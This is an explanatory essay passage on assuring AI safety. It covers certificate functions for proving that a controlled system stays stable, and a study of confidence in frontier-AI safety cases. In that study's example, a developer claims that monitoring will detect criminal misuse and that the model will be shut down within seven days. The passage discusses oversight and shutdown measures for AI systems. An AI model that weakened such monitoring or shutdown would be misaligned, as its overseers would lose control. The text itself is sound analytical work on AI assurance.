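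Ammann's plan describes how researchers hope to extend safety proofs to larger neural networks. It may be impractical to write out a proof that a network running a power grid will always keep the grid stable. Instead, they look for a certificate, a function that gives every state of the system a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number falls at every step until the system reaches its resting state, the system must settle there. One AI can search for such a function, and a small, trusted program can check it. ARIA is also funding work on a version for systems that involve chance, in which the number only has to fall on average.

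The certificate would apply to the grid in the world model, so engineers would still have to show that the real grid behaves the same way and that the network they verified is the one in the control room. Ammann lists the second problem among those the programme has yet to solve. Anyone who uses an AI over the internet has the same problem, because they can't see which system is answering.

### Safety cases for language models

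The developer of a language model can write a safety case without a proof, as the Royal Air Force did for the Nimrod. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how confident such a document should make the people who decide whether to release an AI. The paper uses Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby.

Under Assurance 2.0, the developer first builds a positive case by breaking the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. Every step must be logically valid, and the developer must write down the assumptions this requires. Critics, preferably from outside the company, then look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the link between them. The developer has to answer each defeater or change the system. Finally, somebody decides whether the remaining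 doubts are small enough to accept. Nobody should assign the case a numerical confidence until it has passed all these steps.

Barrett and colleagues try the method on part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The developer claims that if criminals use its AI for a new type of attack, it will discover this and take the AI offline within seven days. The claim depends on three smaller ones:

- Monitoring detects the new type of attack within one day.
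- The developer revises its safety case within five days.
- The developer takes the AI offline within one more day.

Barrett and colleagues assign these claims illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80%, based on the evidence. They also include four supporting assumptions, one for each piece of evidence and one that no time is lost between the steps.

There are two ways to combine the doubts about the smaller claims and the assumptions into a doubt about the main claim. The cautious way is to add them, which sets a floor on confidence in the main claim, as Adams's result does for valid arguments. The three smaller claims contribute doubts of 40%, 10% and 20%, and the four assumptions bring the total above 100%, so the floor is zero. The other way is to multiply the confidences, which gives 43% for the three claims and about 20% once the assumptions are included. To reach 95% by either method,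 the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts, and a full safety case has many more parts.

Barrett and colleagues question the assumptions behind these figures. Multiplication treats the smaller claims as independent, but the same team and budget may be responsible for all three. They say that addition also assumes independence, but the floor it gives holds however the doubts are related. The true figure could be anywhere from zero to 60%, which is the confidence in the weakest claim.

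Both methods also treat every part as necessary, even though quick monitoring could let the developer meet the seven-day deadline with a slow revision. Neither gives more weight to the parts that matter more, such as early detection, which leaves time to try something else if the original plan fails. One odd result is that a careful developer who splits a vague claim into several precise ones will usually get a lower score.

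A low score for the argument doesn't mean the AI is probably dangerous. If the shutdown takes nine days, the attackers may do little harm in the extra two days, or there may never be an attack. As with the pump, the decision-maker also has to estimate how likely the system is to be safe if the argument fails.

The numbers for the individual claims are hard to justify too. Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, play different experts and discuss their estimates until they roughly agreed. The simulated panel gave a 67% chance that a developer's incentives would discourage it from shutting its AI down. Repeated runs differed by only about six percentage points, but 50 copies of one model can all make the same mistake. In a separate interview study of 19 people who work with safety cases, only one had a favourable view of putting numbers on confidence. Bloomfield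 and Rushby themselves recommend using the figures to compare arguments or to find the weakest part of one, and attach little meaning to the absolute values.

A formal proof could strengthen some parts of this case. For example, the developer might prove that its shutdown command stops every copy of the AI. But the evidence for the third claim is a successful drill, and the proof would not reduce the main doubt about that claim, which is whether executives would follow the procedure when a shutdown would cost them money.
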